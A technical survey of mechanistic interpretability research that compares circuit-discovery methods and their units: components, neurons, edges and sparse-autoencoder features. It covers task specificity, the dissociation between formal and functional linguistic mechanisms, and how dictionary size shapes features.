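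EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five points, at activities of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the average gradient is 0.6 and the estimated drop is 1.2, which is much closer to the true value.

RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. It treats the attention weights, the rescaling steps and the effect of the activation function as constants, which leaves only sums and products. If a block multiplies two signals, 2 and 3, the result is 6, but multiplying each signal by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP therefore halves the gradient through each product so that the credit adds up to 6.

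Li and Subramani scored every unit on 1,000 examples per task. In their main analysis, the circuit Cᵢ of example i is the top-scoring 10% of units, and the task's circuit S contains the units that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. They measured consistency as reuse:

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

They then set the units in S to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Necessity compares this with removing a matched random set:

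necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

For specificity, they removed each task's circuit in turn and tested the model on all six tasks:

specificity gap for task A = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit harms task A as much as removing its own.

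### Components recur, neurons are specific

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The models have almost no separate components for separate tasks. They do have neurons whose removal mainly harms one task, but these make up only a small share of what the search picks out on any single example.

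Even 3.9% reuse is more than chance would produce. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the units, almost no unit would appear in half of the circuits, so reuse would be close to zero for both components and neurons. Removing the few neurons that do recur also does far more harm than removing random neurons.

The gap for components under RelP averaged 5.4 points across the five models, but it was 13.1 and 13.7 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three.

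The results of any such test may depend on the type of ablation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing it can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Li and Subramani therefore repeated their tests, setting units to their average activity instead of zero. The gaps became 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons, so the contrast between components and neurons does not depend on setting units to zero.

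Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training. Reuse of components was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still close to guessing on addition and the multiple-choice tasks, and then declined. The same components can evidently recur across examples of a task the model cannot yet do, so high reuse is weaker evidence of a mechanism than it may seem.

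### How coarse units inflate overlap

Component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average under EAP-IG and by about 0.38 under RelP, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19 in every model, except those for the two ARC tasks, which come from the same benchmark and overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

Two tasks can overlap heavily in the large units they use even when they depend on entirely separate neurons. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks with 9,216 neurons each. Suppose tasks A and B each depend on 60 neurons scattered at random over these blocks, with no neurons in common. The chance that a given block contains none of A's neurons is (25/26)⁶⁰, or about 10%, so A's neurons occupy about 90% of the blocks, and so do B's.

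| Unit | Size of A's circuit | Units shared with B's circuit | Overlap | B's neurons lost when A's circuit is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| MLP block | about 23.5 | about 21 | 0.83 | about 54 of 60 |

The two tasks share nothing in this example, but an analyst who works with blocks will find that their circuits are nearly the same and that neither can be removed without the other.

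A further problem with the real Gemma circuits is that they would overlap heavily whatever the tasks were, because EAP-IG ranks almost every MLP block above almost every head. A circuit containing a tenth of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components has about 24 units, nearly all of them MLP blocks. The model has only 26 such blocks, so any two sets of 24 must share at least 22, which gives an overlap of at least 22/26, or 0.85. The overlaps that Li and Subramani measured in the Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1, because the tasks' circuits differ somewhat in size. The Llama and Qwen models have many more heads, so this limit does not apply to them, but their component circuits still overlapped far more than chance predicts.

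Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, tested how much of a retained block a task needs. They trained a mask value m, between 0 and 1, for every block, head and neuron of GPT-2 at the same time:

activity = m × clean activity + (1 − m) × corrupted activity

Training rewards the circuit for preserving the right answers and penalises it for every unit it keeps. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1, and switching off a block switches off everything inside it. The next table compares the results with those of Edge Pruning, an earlier method that removes connections between components.

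| Task | MLP neurons removed, Edge Pruning | MLP neurons removed, Haider | Accuracy, Edge Pruning | Accuracy, Haider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0% | 73.6% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Matching a pronoun to a name | 0% | 91.1% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Choosing a later year | 0% | 90.9% | 97.0% | 99.2% |

The zeros result partly from the design of Edge Pruning, which can drop a neuron only by disconnecting its whole block. But they also show how coarse units can mislead, because the circuit contains every MLP neuron in the model even though the tasks don't need most of them.

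### What else changes between the two levels

Li and Subramani's comparison comes closer than most to changing only the granularity, but it also changes other things. Neurons exist only in MLP blocks, so the neuron-level circuits leave out attention. A task that depends mainly on attention heads therefore cannot have a complete neuron-level circuit.

Removing a component circuit also removes more of the model than removing a neuron circuit. On average, a neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 2,242 neurons, just under 1% of the total, while a component circuit under EAP-IG contains most of the MLP blocks. A language model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at every task. If that happens whichever circuit is removed, the specificity gap has to be close to zero.

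Circuit size explains part of the result. When Li and Subramani raised the share of top-scoring units they kept from 10% to 30%, the gap for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. When they kept only the top 1% of components, the circuit for addition became specific in most models. But even the largest neuron circuits were much more specific than component circuits generally were, so the size of the unit probably matters apart from circuit size.

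### Dictionary features behave like neurons

Dictionary features might combine the strengths of both levels if each feature captured a concept that recurs across a task. Li and Subramani could test this in Gemma 2 2B because Google had published sparse autoencoders for the model, one for the residual stream after each layer.

| Unit | Number in the model | Mean reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
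|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 234 | over 90% | −0.2% |
| Neuron | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Dictionary feature | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features are as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency comes from addition, where reuse rises from 4% for neurons to 41% for features. Dictionary size does not seem to limit consistency. Dictionaries four times as large tend to split one feature into several, and with them reuse stayed the same on two of the three tasks tested and fell slightly on addition.

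The feature circuits were also about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, averaging 226 units. Part of the difference arises because the researchers scored only features whose activity differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. The top 10% therefore meant roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features per example, compared with about 24,000 neurons. Even so, removing these few features did about as much damage as removing the neurons.

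Moving from neurons to features changes the basis but keeps the number of units within a factor of two, and the conclusion about modularity hardly changes. In the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues, by contrast, a new basis revealed modules that were not visible in the neurons. The comparison between neurons and features has two weaknesses. The features describe the residual stream, which also carries the output of attention, so the site changes along with the basis. The autoencoders also miss between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani left that remainder in place during ablation, so it may have preserved some of what the features encode.

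### Tasks that break the pattern

Removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. One possible reason is that the neuron circuit excludes attention heads, which make up the best-known circuit for this task, found in GPT-2 Small. But removing the 256 dictionary features that recurred across examples also left accuracy unchanged, at 100%, even though those features come from the residual stream, which includes the heads' output. When Li and Subramani instead removed each example's own top-scoring features, the probability of the right name fell more than 100,000-fold. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

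Li and Subramani tested whether the unshared parts of two overlapping circuits matter to only one task. They split each pair of component circuits into a shared part and two unshared parts, then removed each part separately. Addition was the only task whose unshared components mattered mainly to that task. Removing the components found only in addition's circuit lowered accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the unshared components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Overlap between circuits therefore does not fully explain why removing one task's circuit harms other tasks.

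Boolean logic showed low necessity at every level. This is weak evidence about its circuits, because several of the models were not far above chance on the task to begin with.

### One MLP block, described in two bases

Neurons may look like poor units partly because researchers have measured them in the wrong place. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with dictionary features used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, after the matrix W₂ has mixed the neurons together. Their paper compares these coordinates with the neurons' activations, which are the input to W₂.

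They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The parents", which calls for "are" and not "is". The score m is the model's preference for the right form of the verb over the wrong one. They replaced everything outside a circuit with its average activity and computed

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where m(nothing) is the score when every unit is at its average. They also computed the same ratio after removing the circuit and keeping the rest, which should give a value close to zero if the circuit contains everything that matters.

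Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates at similar faithfulness. When integrated gradients, a method related to EAP-IG, was applied directly to the units, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than dictionary-feature circuits. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons gave almost perfect scores on both measures. Neurons also did much better than output coordinates in tests on two Gemma 2 models.

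The number of units cannot explain the hundredfold difference. The output coordinates need the larger circuit, even though each block of this model has only 4,096 of them and 14,336 neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the neurons, unlike the output coordinates, form a privileged basis. The neurons have this property because the activation function acts on each of them separately.

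A small case shows the effect. Suppose one neuron signals whether the subject is plural, and W₂ writes this signal equally to four output coordinates, giving each the value 1/2. A later layer reads the signal by multiplying each coordinate by 1/2 and adding the results:

4 × (1/2 × 1/2) = 1

A circuit of neurons needs one unit to keep the whole signal, while a circuit of output coordinates needs all four because each carries a quarter of it. In a real model, W₂ can spread a neuron's signal over thousands of coordinates.

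W₂ also compresses the activity into fewer dimensions, so this is not a pure rotation. But the dictionary features that did well in the comparison included features of the MLP output, which are other directions in the same activity. This suggests that the output contains the relevant signals in a compact form and that its coordinates are a poor way to pick them out.

Arora and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the finding that neurons rarely recur, but the two studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over all the training sentences and never asked whether individual sentences use the same neurons. Their sentences also follow a few fixed templates and depend on a single distinction, which makes recurrence more likely. (They counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, and the attention heads kept working normally throughout,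 so 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.)

The size of the circuits may matter even more. The smallest circuits that Li and Subramani extracted from a single example contained 1% of the neurons, or at least 2,290. That is more than ten times as many as Arora and colleagues needed. If only a few hundred neurons matter much, most of the others were included because of small and possibly noisy scores, and they would lower the measured reuse. Testing how often the top few hundred neurons recur would show how much of the inconsistency comes from circuit size.

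At least some neurons play the same role across examples. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned model 50 questions about state capitals, such as which city is the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and changed the activity of one neuron. For most of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP both estimate the effect of patching, but they select quite different circuits. For the same task and model, their component circuits overlap by 0.23 on average and their neuron circuits by 0.16. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56, so changing the search method changes the component circuit more than changing the task does.

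These low overlaps could mean that the model has several sets of units that work equally well, or that at least one method selects units poorly. The ablations suggest a different explanation at each level. The two methods' neuron circuits have almost the same necessity, 0.49 and 0.50, and similar specificity, so they may be different samples from a larger set of relevant neurons. The component circuits are not interchangeable, since removing EAP-IG's does much more damage than removing a random set (0.56), while removing RelP's does only slightly more (0.11).

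This does not make RelP the worse method in general, since Arora and colleagues found that it did about as well as the best alternatives on a standard benchmark that tests connections between components. But a claim about which components form the circuit for a task has little support if it comes from only one method.

### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

A circuit can also consist of connections between components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 such circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, and the researchers varied how common the words were. Their search method, ACDC, checks connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

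They scored the same circuits in two ways. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, so a component with one selected connection out of fifty keeps all fifty. Both evaluations use the same model and test inputs, and differ only in the size of the unit the analyst preserves.

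The researchers tested a shared core made up of the connections that ACDC had selected for every word frequency. Depending on the model, its accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at the edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at the source level. The difference between the two levels grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest. A circuit that looks nearly sufficient when the analyst keeps whole components may depend heavily on connections that the search never selected.

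Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether circuits with different connections function differently. In the largest model, three circuits extracted using equally common words shared only 21% to 27% of their connections. Yet across all the models, circuits did about as well on another extraction's test data as on their own. Connections selected for only one word frequency improved accuracy on the other frequencies almost as much as on that one. To check that their method could detect a real difference in function, the team trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the method found functionally different circuits in them.

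Low overlap is therefore poor evidence that two tasks use different mechanisms, and the example with scattered neurons showed that high overlap is poor evidence that they share one. Li and Subramani have stronger evidence for specific neurons than an overlap score, because they removed the neurons and measured the damage to each task.

### Shared parts as reusable machinery

Li and Subramani mostly treat low specificity as a limitation of circuits, but they also suggest that training may favour operations that serve many tasks, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text. This reuse could help a model generalise. On this view, the overlap reflects how the model works, and the shared components are worth studying for their own sake.

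Under EAP-IG, 17 components of Llama 3.2 3B appear in all six tasks' circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. The researchers took a first look at the heads but did not analyse the MLP blocks. One head sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that probably has little to do with any task. Another concentrates on whatever the task is about, giving 34% of its attention to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in indirect object identification. That head fits the idea of a reusable operation.

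Two tasks can need the same part without sharing an algorithm. Cutting a building's power stops both the lifts and the lights, but doesn't show that they work the same way. Researchers had previously taken shared heads as a sign of a shared algorithm, for example when 78% of the heads in one GPT-2 circuit reappeared in the circuit for another task. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so that inference is doubtful unless the researcher also shows that the shared parts aren't needed for every task.

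The choice of replacement activity could help separate general support from task-specific work. Setting a block's activity to zero removes everything the block does. Haider and colleagues instead replaced it with the block's activity on the paired corrupted prompt, which removes only what differs between the two prompts, so a block that does the same general work for both can drop out of the circuit. Under that test, GPT-2 could do without half of its MLP blocks for indirect object identification and three quarters for matching pronouns to names. GPT-2 is an older and smaller model, and only the first task is among Li and Subramani's six, but the results suggest that some blocks shared by all six circuits might also drop out under the same replacement.

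## Grammar and reasoning in language models: when the measure matters more than the unit

Research on the human brain suggests that language has its own network, separate from the areas used for reasoning. If language models are organised in the same way, tasks that test grammar should share a mechanism, and tasks that test reasoning should use others.

### The language network in the brain

Researchers find the language network by scanning people while they read sentences and lists of non-words, and keeping the areas that respond more to the sentences. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, place its core in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. It responds to both speech and text, but not in the same way to arithmetic, music or computer code. Brain injuries also suggest that grammar and arithmetic are separate. In 2005 Rosemary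 Varley and colleagues described patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic, including calculations with a nested structure.

Grammar and word meaning do not seem to have separate areas within the brain's language network. In 2020, Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues found no part of the network that was selective for syntax over word meaning. They measured fMRI voxels, which each contain many neurons, so individual neurons could still specialise.

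Some neuroscientists dispute this account. Elliot Murphy and Oscar Woolnough object that it relies too heavily on selectivity in fMRI, and Stephanie Forkel and Peter Hagoort question whether the form of language can be separated from its use at all. Other evidence comes from magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity by the millisecond. Law and Pylkkänen (2021), in *Lists with and without Syntax*, showed people the same three nouns either inside a sentence or inside a longer list. Activity was higher for the sentence than for the list about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. Matar, Dirani and colleagues (2021), in *Left posterior temporal cortex is sensitive to syntax*, compared Arabic expressions that described the same thing with different grammar. Both experiments found an effect of grammar with meaning held nearly constant, but neither shows that an area processes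 only grammar, because an area that responds to grammar may also respond to word meaning.

In 2024 Kyle Mahowald and colleagues applied the distinction to language models. In their terms, "formal" competence is getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meanings, and "functional" competence is using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. They suggested that models might reason better if the two were separate. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) objects that finding specialised circuits for something like noun–verb agreement does not justify dividing competence in this way.

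### Ten tasks at three granularities

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", choosing "never" or "ever", naming a category (roses are flowers) and giving the singular or plural of an invented word such as "trult". Their functional tasks were indirect object identification, remembering which box holds an object, remembering an object's colour, choosing a later year and naming a country's capital.

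They ranked the connections between components (edges) with EAP-IG. For each task, they kept the fewest top-ranked edges that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance and replaced the activity on all other edges with activity from a corrupted prompt. They then repeated the search with whole components (nodes) and with "neurons", their term for the coordinates of each head's or MLP block's output, not the hidden activations inside the block.

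The edge circuits gave little sign of a shared grammar region. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. The highest overlaps were between closely similar tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country (0.43). Differences in circuit size also limit the overlap. The circuit for subject–verb agreement had 0.71% of the edges on average, and the one for colours had 3.00%. At those sizes, the overlap could not exceed 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

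Nodes and output coordinates did not reveal a grammar region either. The raw scores are hard to compare across levels because the node circuits contained about a quarter of the model, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.14. Two random sets with 2% of the edges would overlap by only 0.01.

All the functional tasks were written in English, so some of their overlap with the formal tasks might come from reading English. To check this, Hanna and colleagues added arithmetic in symbols and a task of repeating the last of four random tokens. These tasks still overlapped with the formal tasks by 0.09 on average, so reading English cannot explain most of the overlap.

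### Running one task's circuit on another task

The second measure, cross-task faithfulness, tests whether one task's circuit can perform another task. To test task B's circuit on task A, the researchers run the model on a prompt from A, keep the normal activity inside B's circuit, and fill in everything else from a corrupted version of the same prompt:

cross-task faithfulness = (score with B's circuit − score on corrupted prompt) / (score of whole model − score on corrupted prompt)

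A value of 1 means B's circuit does task A as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on the corrupted prompt. The table compares the two measures for the same edge circuits.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

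Circuits do better on tasks from their own group, but still perform poorly. A typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. The division was clearest when Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, and all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The groups separated more clearly with nodes and output coordinates than with edges.

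Circuit size may explain part of that improvement, because a node circuit keeps every connection of each component it includes. Keeping them all also raised scores in the tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues.

### Why the two measures disagree

Overlap counts every edge equally, while cross-task faithfulness depends on how much each edge contributes. Suppose that grammar task A has a circuit of ten edges. One strong edge provides 55% of the performance, the other nine provide 5% each, and the contributions add up. The circuits for grammar task B and reasoning task C also have ten edges each. B's circuit includes A's strong edge and none of A's others, while C's includes five of A's weak edges.

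| Circuit tested on task A | Edges shared with A | Overlap with A | Performance on A recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (grammar) | 1 strong | 1/19 = 0.05 | 55% |
| C (reasoning) | 5 weak | 5/15 = 0.33 | 25% |

By overlap, A is closer to the reasoning task, but by cross-task faithfulness it is closer to the other grammar task.

The measures can also disagree when the edges' contributions are not additive. If ten edges form a chain, a circuit with nine of them and one unrelated edge has an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, with the chain, but it may recover nothing because the chain is broken.

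Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of how similar two mechanisms are because it gives more weight to important units. But they note that a circuit can score well partly because it leaves out units that work against the right answer, so a high score does not prove that two mechanisms are the same. Measuring overlap is closer to what neuroscientists do when they compare the locations of two functions in a brain scan.

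Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found the same disagreement in five more models. Overlap between language and arithmetic circuits was low, but so was overlap between most other pairs, and cross-task faithfulness separated language from arithmetic more clearly. Their tasks also help rule out vocabulary as the explanation. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, while the circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out were not. They also tried to make a language task and an arithmetic task as alike as possible. One asked for a word that depends on a sentence's structure, and the other asked for the first term to calculate in an expression. Neither task's circuit could do the other task well.

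### The backbone of MLP blocks

Every MLP block appeared in every one of Hanna's edge circuits. Most of the edges common to all tasks ran between MLP blocks, and they spanned the whole depth of the model, which suggests that the tasks share more than an early stage for reading the input. The blocks' contribution is uncertain, since other researchers have linked MLP blocks to combining tokens into words, storing facts and carrying out task-specific steps.

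When Hanna and colleagues excluded this backbone, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Some of the excluded edges must therefore have differed between tasks. If every task had used all of them, circuits of equal size would have shared at least half their edges and overlapped by at least a third, three times the measured median. The tasks seem to share the blocks much more than the connections to and from them.

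### Language-selective units and the outlier objection

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive conclusion by adapting the brain-scanning test. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and recorded every coordinate of each layer's output. They selected the units whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences.

Setting the most selective 0.125% of units to zero clearly reduced scores on three language benchmarks, while doing the same to random units had little effect. With 1% set to zero, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". Like the brain's language network, the selected units responded more to sentences than to scrambled words. When the researchers looked for reasoning and social units in the same way, they found specialised reasoning units in only three of the ten models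 and specialised social units in only four.

Hanna and colleagues argue that outliers could explain the damage. Some units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and just rounding those values can ruin a model's performance. Setting them to zero also creates activity unlike anything the model normally produces. If the test selected such units, ablating them would harm language along with everything else. A random sample would contain few of them, so it is a weak control. The benchmarks all test language, so they cannot show whether reasoning survived.

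The objection is weaker as an account of how the units were selected. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked them by a t-statistic:

t = (mean size on sentences − mean size on non-words) / standard error of the difference

Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of t by 20, so t stays the same. A unit with high activity ranks high only if it also responds consistently more to sentences.

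Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested the selection step more directly. They chose units in seven models by comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, for 67 points of grammar. When they chose units separately from each half of the data, 63% to 95% of the units were the same. When they instead compared two arbitrary groups of grammatical sentences, only 1.03% of the units recurred, about what chance would give, whereas a method that simply picked outliers would have picked the same units again.

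Ablating the units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, and the effect remained when the researchers set the units to their average activity instead of zero. But the effect ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another, and the random units were again not matched for size.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results also match Hanna's in one respect, since they found no general grammar units. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 points of grammar. Different kinds of grammatical agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and "books", shared units, but many other kinds of grammar did not. Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that they searched only the model's own coordinates, so they could have missed a shared subspace like those Saha and colleagues looked for.

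The method has had less success outside language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that ablating units selected for mathematics often harmed social reasoning more than ablating units selected for social reasoning did.

### A newer test in which overlap does separate language

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied hidden MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons by attribution patching, the simpler method that EAP-IG builds on.

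This time overlap revealed a division. Two language tasks shared 9.9% of their neurons on average, while a language task and a task from another group shared 1.0%. The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with activity from an altered prompt and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Doing this to a language task's neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks from other groups. The division was weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant.

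These ablations answer much of the outlier objection for the neurons that Han and colleagues selected. Ablating units that are vital to everything would have harmed the other groups too. When the researchers also set the neurons to zero in one model, as AlKhamissi and colleagues had done, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points on the rest.

The conflict with Hanna's overlap results may come largely from the cut-off. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger sets of neurons, keeping the models, tasks and type of unit the same:

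| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within a group | Overlap between groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Hanna's circuits of output coordinates were larger still, closer in size to the node circuits. At that size, the overlap scores could easily fail to show a division among the most important units. The type of unit may matter too, because a block's output mixes its hidden neurons. Testing whether it does would require applying the same cut-off to both types of unit in the same model.

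The choice of tasks probably helped as well. Five of Han's eight language tasks test some form of agreement, and three of those test agreement between a word like "this" and its noun. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had already found that different kinds of agreement share units. Some of the overlap that Han and colleagues attribute to language in general may therefore be specific to agreement. Similar wording is a less likely explanation, since the division remained after they controlled for similarity between prompts.

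Even when the type of unit stays the same, how units are ranked by importance can change the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for units specific to English or Chinese in 17 models. When the researchers ranked units by gradient times activation, ablating the Chinese units impaired the model's Chinese more than its English in every case, but the English units showed no clear selectivity in 12 of the 17 models. The asymmetry reversed under a different measure of importance.

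## Dictionary size: how many features one concept becomes

A language model has a fixed number of heads and neurons, but the analyst chooses how many features its dictionary has. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, which split into two in the next and eleven in the largest.

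### How an autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder first turns a layer's activity x into one number per feature. It then adds up the features' directions, in those amounts, to approximate x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + c

Here eᵢ is the encoder vector of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and bᵢ and c are learned constants. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features are inactive on most tokens. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

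loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activity of the features. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active features on each token.

Neither term depends on how the language model uses the activity. Training therefore favours any set of features that reproduces the activity while keeping both terms low, and the size of the dictionary limits which sets are available.

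### Six features or nine

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose that each colour and shape has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others. A blue square then produces the activity "blue" + "square". A dictionary of six features can reconstruct any object by activating one colour and one shape. A dictionary of nine can instead have a feature for every combination, so each object activates only one. Since "blue" + "square" has length √2, the combined feature needs an activation of √2, while the two separate features need an activation of 1 each.

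| | Six separate features | Nine combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Features active per object | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty per object | 2λ | about 1.41λ |
| Features that carry "blue" | 1 | 3 |
| Effect of removing them on a blue object | Colour lost, shape kept | Colour and shape lost |
| Overlap between the features for "blue" and for "square" | 0 | 1/5 |

Both dictionaries can reproduce every object, but the larger one has a lower penalty. With six features, an analyst would conclude that colour and shape are separate modules. With nine features from the same network, the analyst would find that neither can be removed without the other. The combined features also point in new directions, so enlarging a dictionary changes the basis as well as the granularity.

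### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small to see what the larger ones add. They then inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a test they call stitching. If a feature lowered the reconstruction error, it carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raised the error, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

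They could largely predict the outcome from the cosine similarity between the new feature's direction and the nearest existing one (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), so they classed features with a similarity below 0.7 as new. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary were new compared with the 768-feature one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding the new features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

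Most of the other features were finer versions of old ones, but some resembled several old features, as a "blue square" feature would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary. It learned 2,304 simpler parts and used about four of them to represent each feature. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

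Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts).

There is strong evidence that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, since they lack information that larger ones capture. Much larger dictionaries have gaps too. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary needs around a billion working features before a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens gets its own feature. But a missing feature does not always mean missing information. They point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

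The evidence that the features aren't atomic is weaker. The simpler parts explain 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the remaining 45% may include something specific to Einstein. The parts also come from another autoencoder whose size the researchers chose, so they may not be atomic either.

On uniqueness, dictionaries of different sizes contain different features, but 94% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in another of the same size. In this experiment, size therefore affected the features more than the randomness of training did. All these results concern sparse autoencoders, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist for another method to find.

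### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l". Splitting can make a concept look spread out. When one San Francisco feature splits into eleven, an analyst who ablates only one of them may see little effect and conclude that the model's knowledge of the city has no particular location. Ablating all eleven might give the same result as ablating the single feature in the small dictionary, but the analyst has to find them first.

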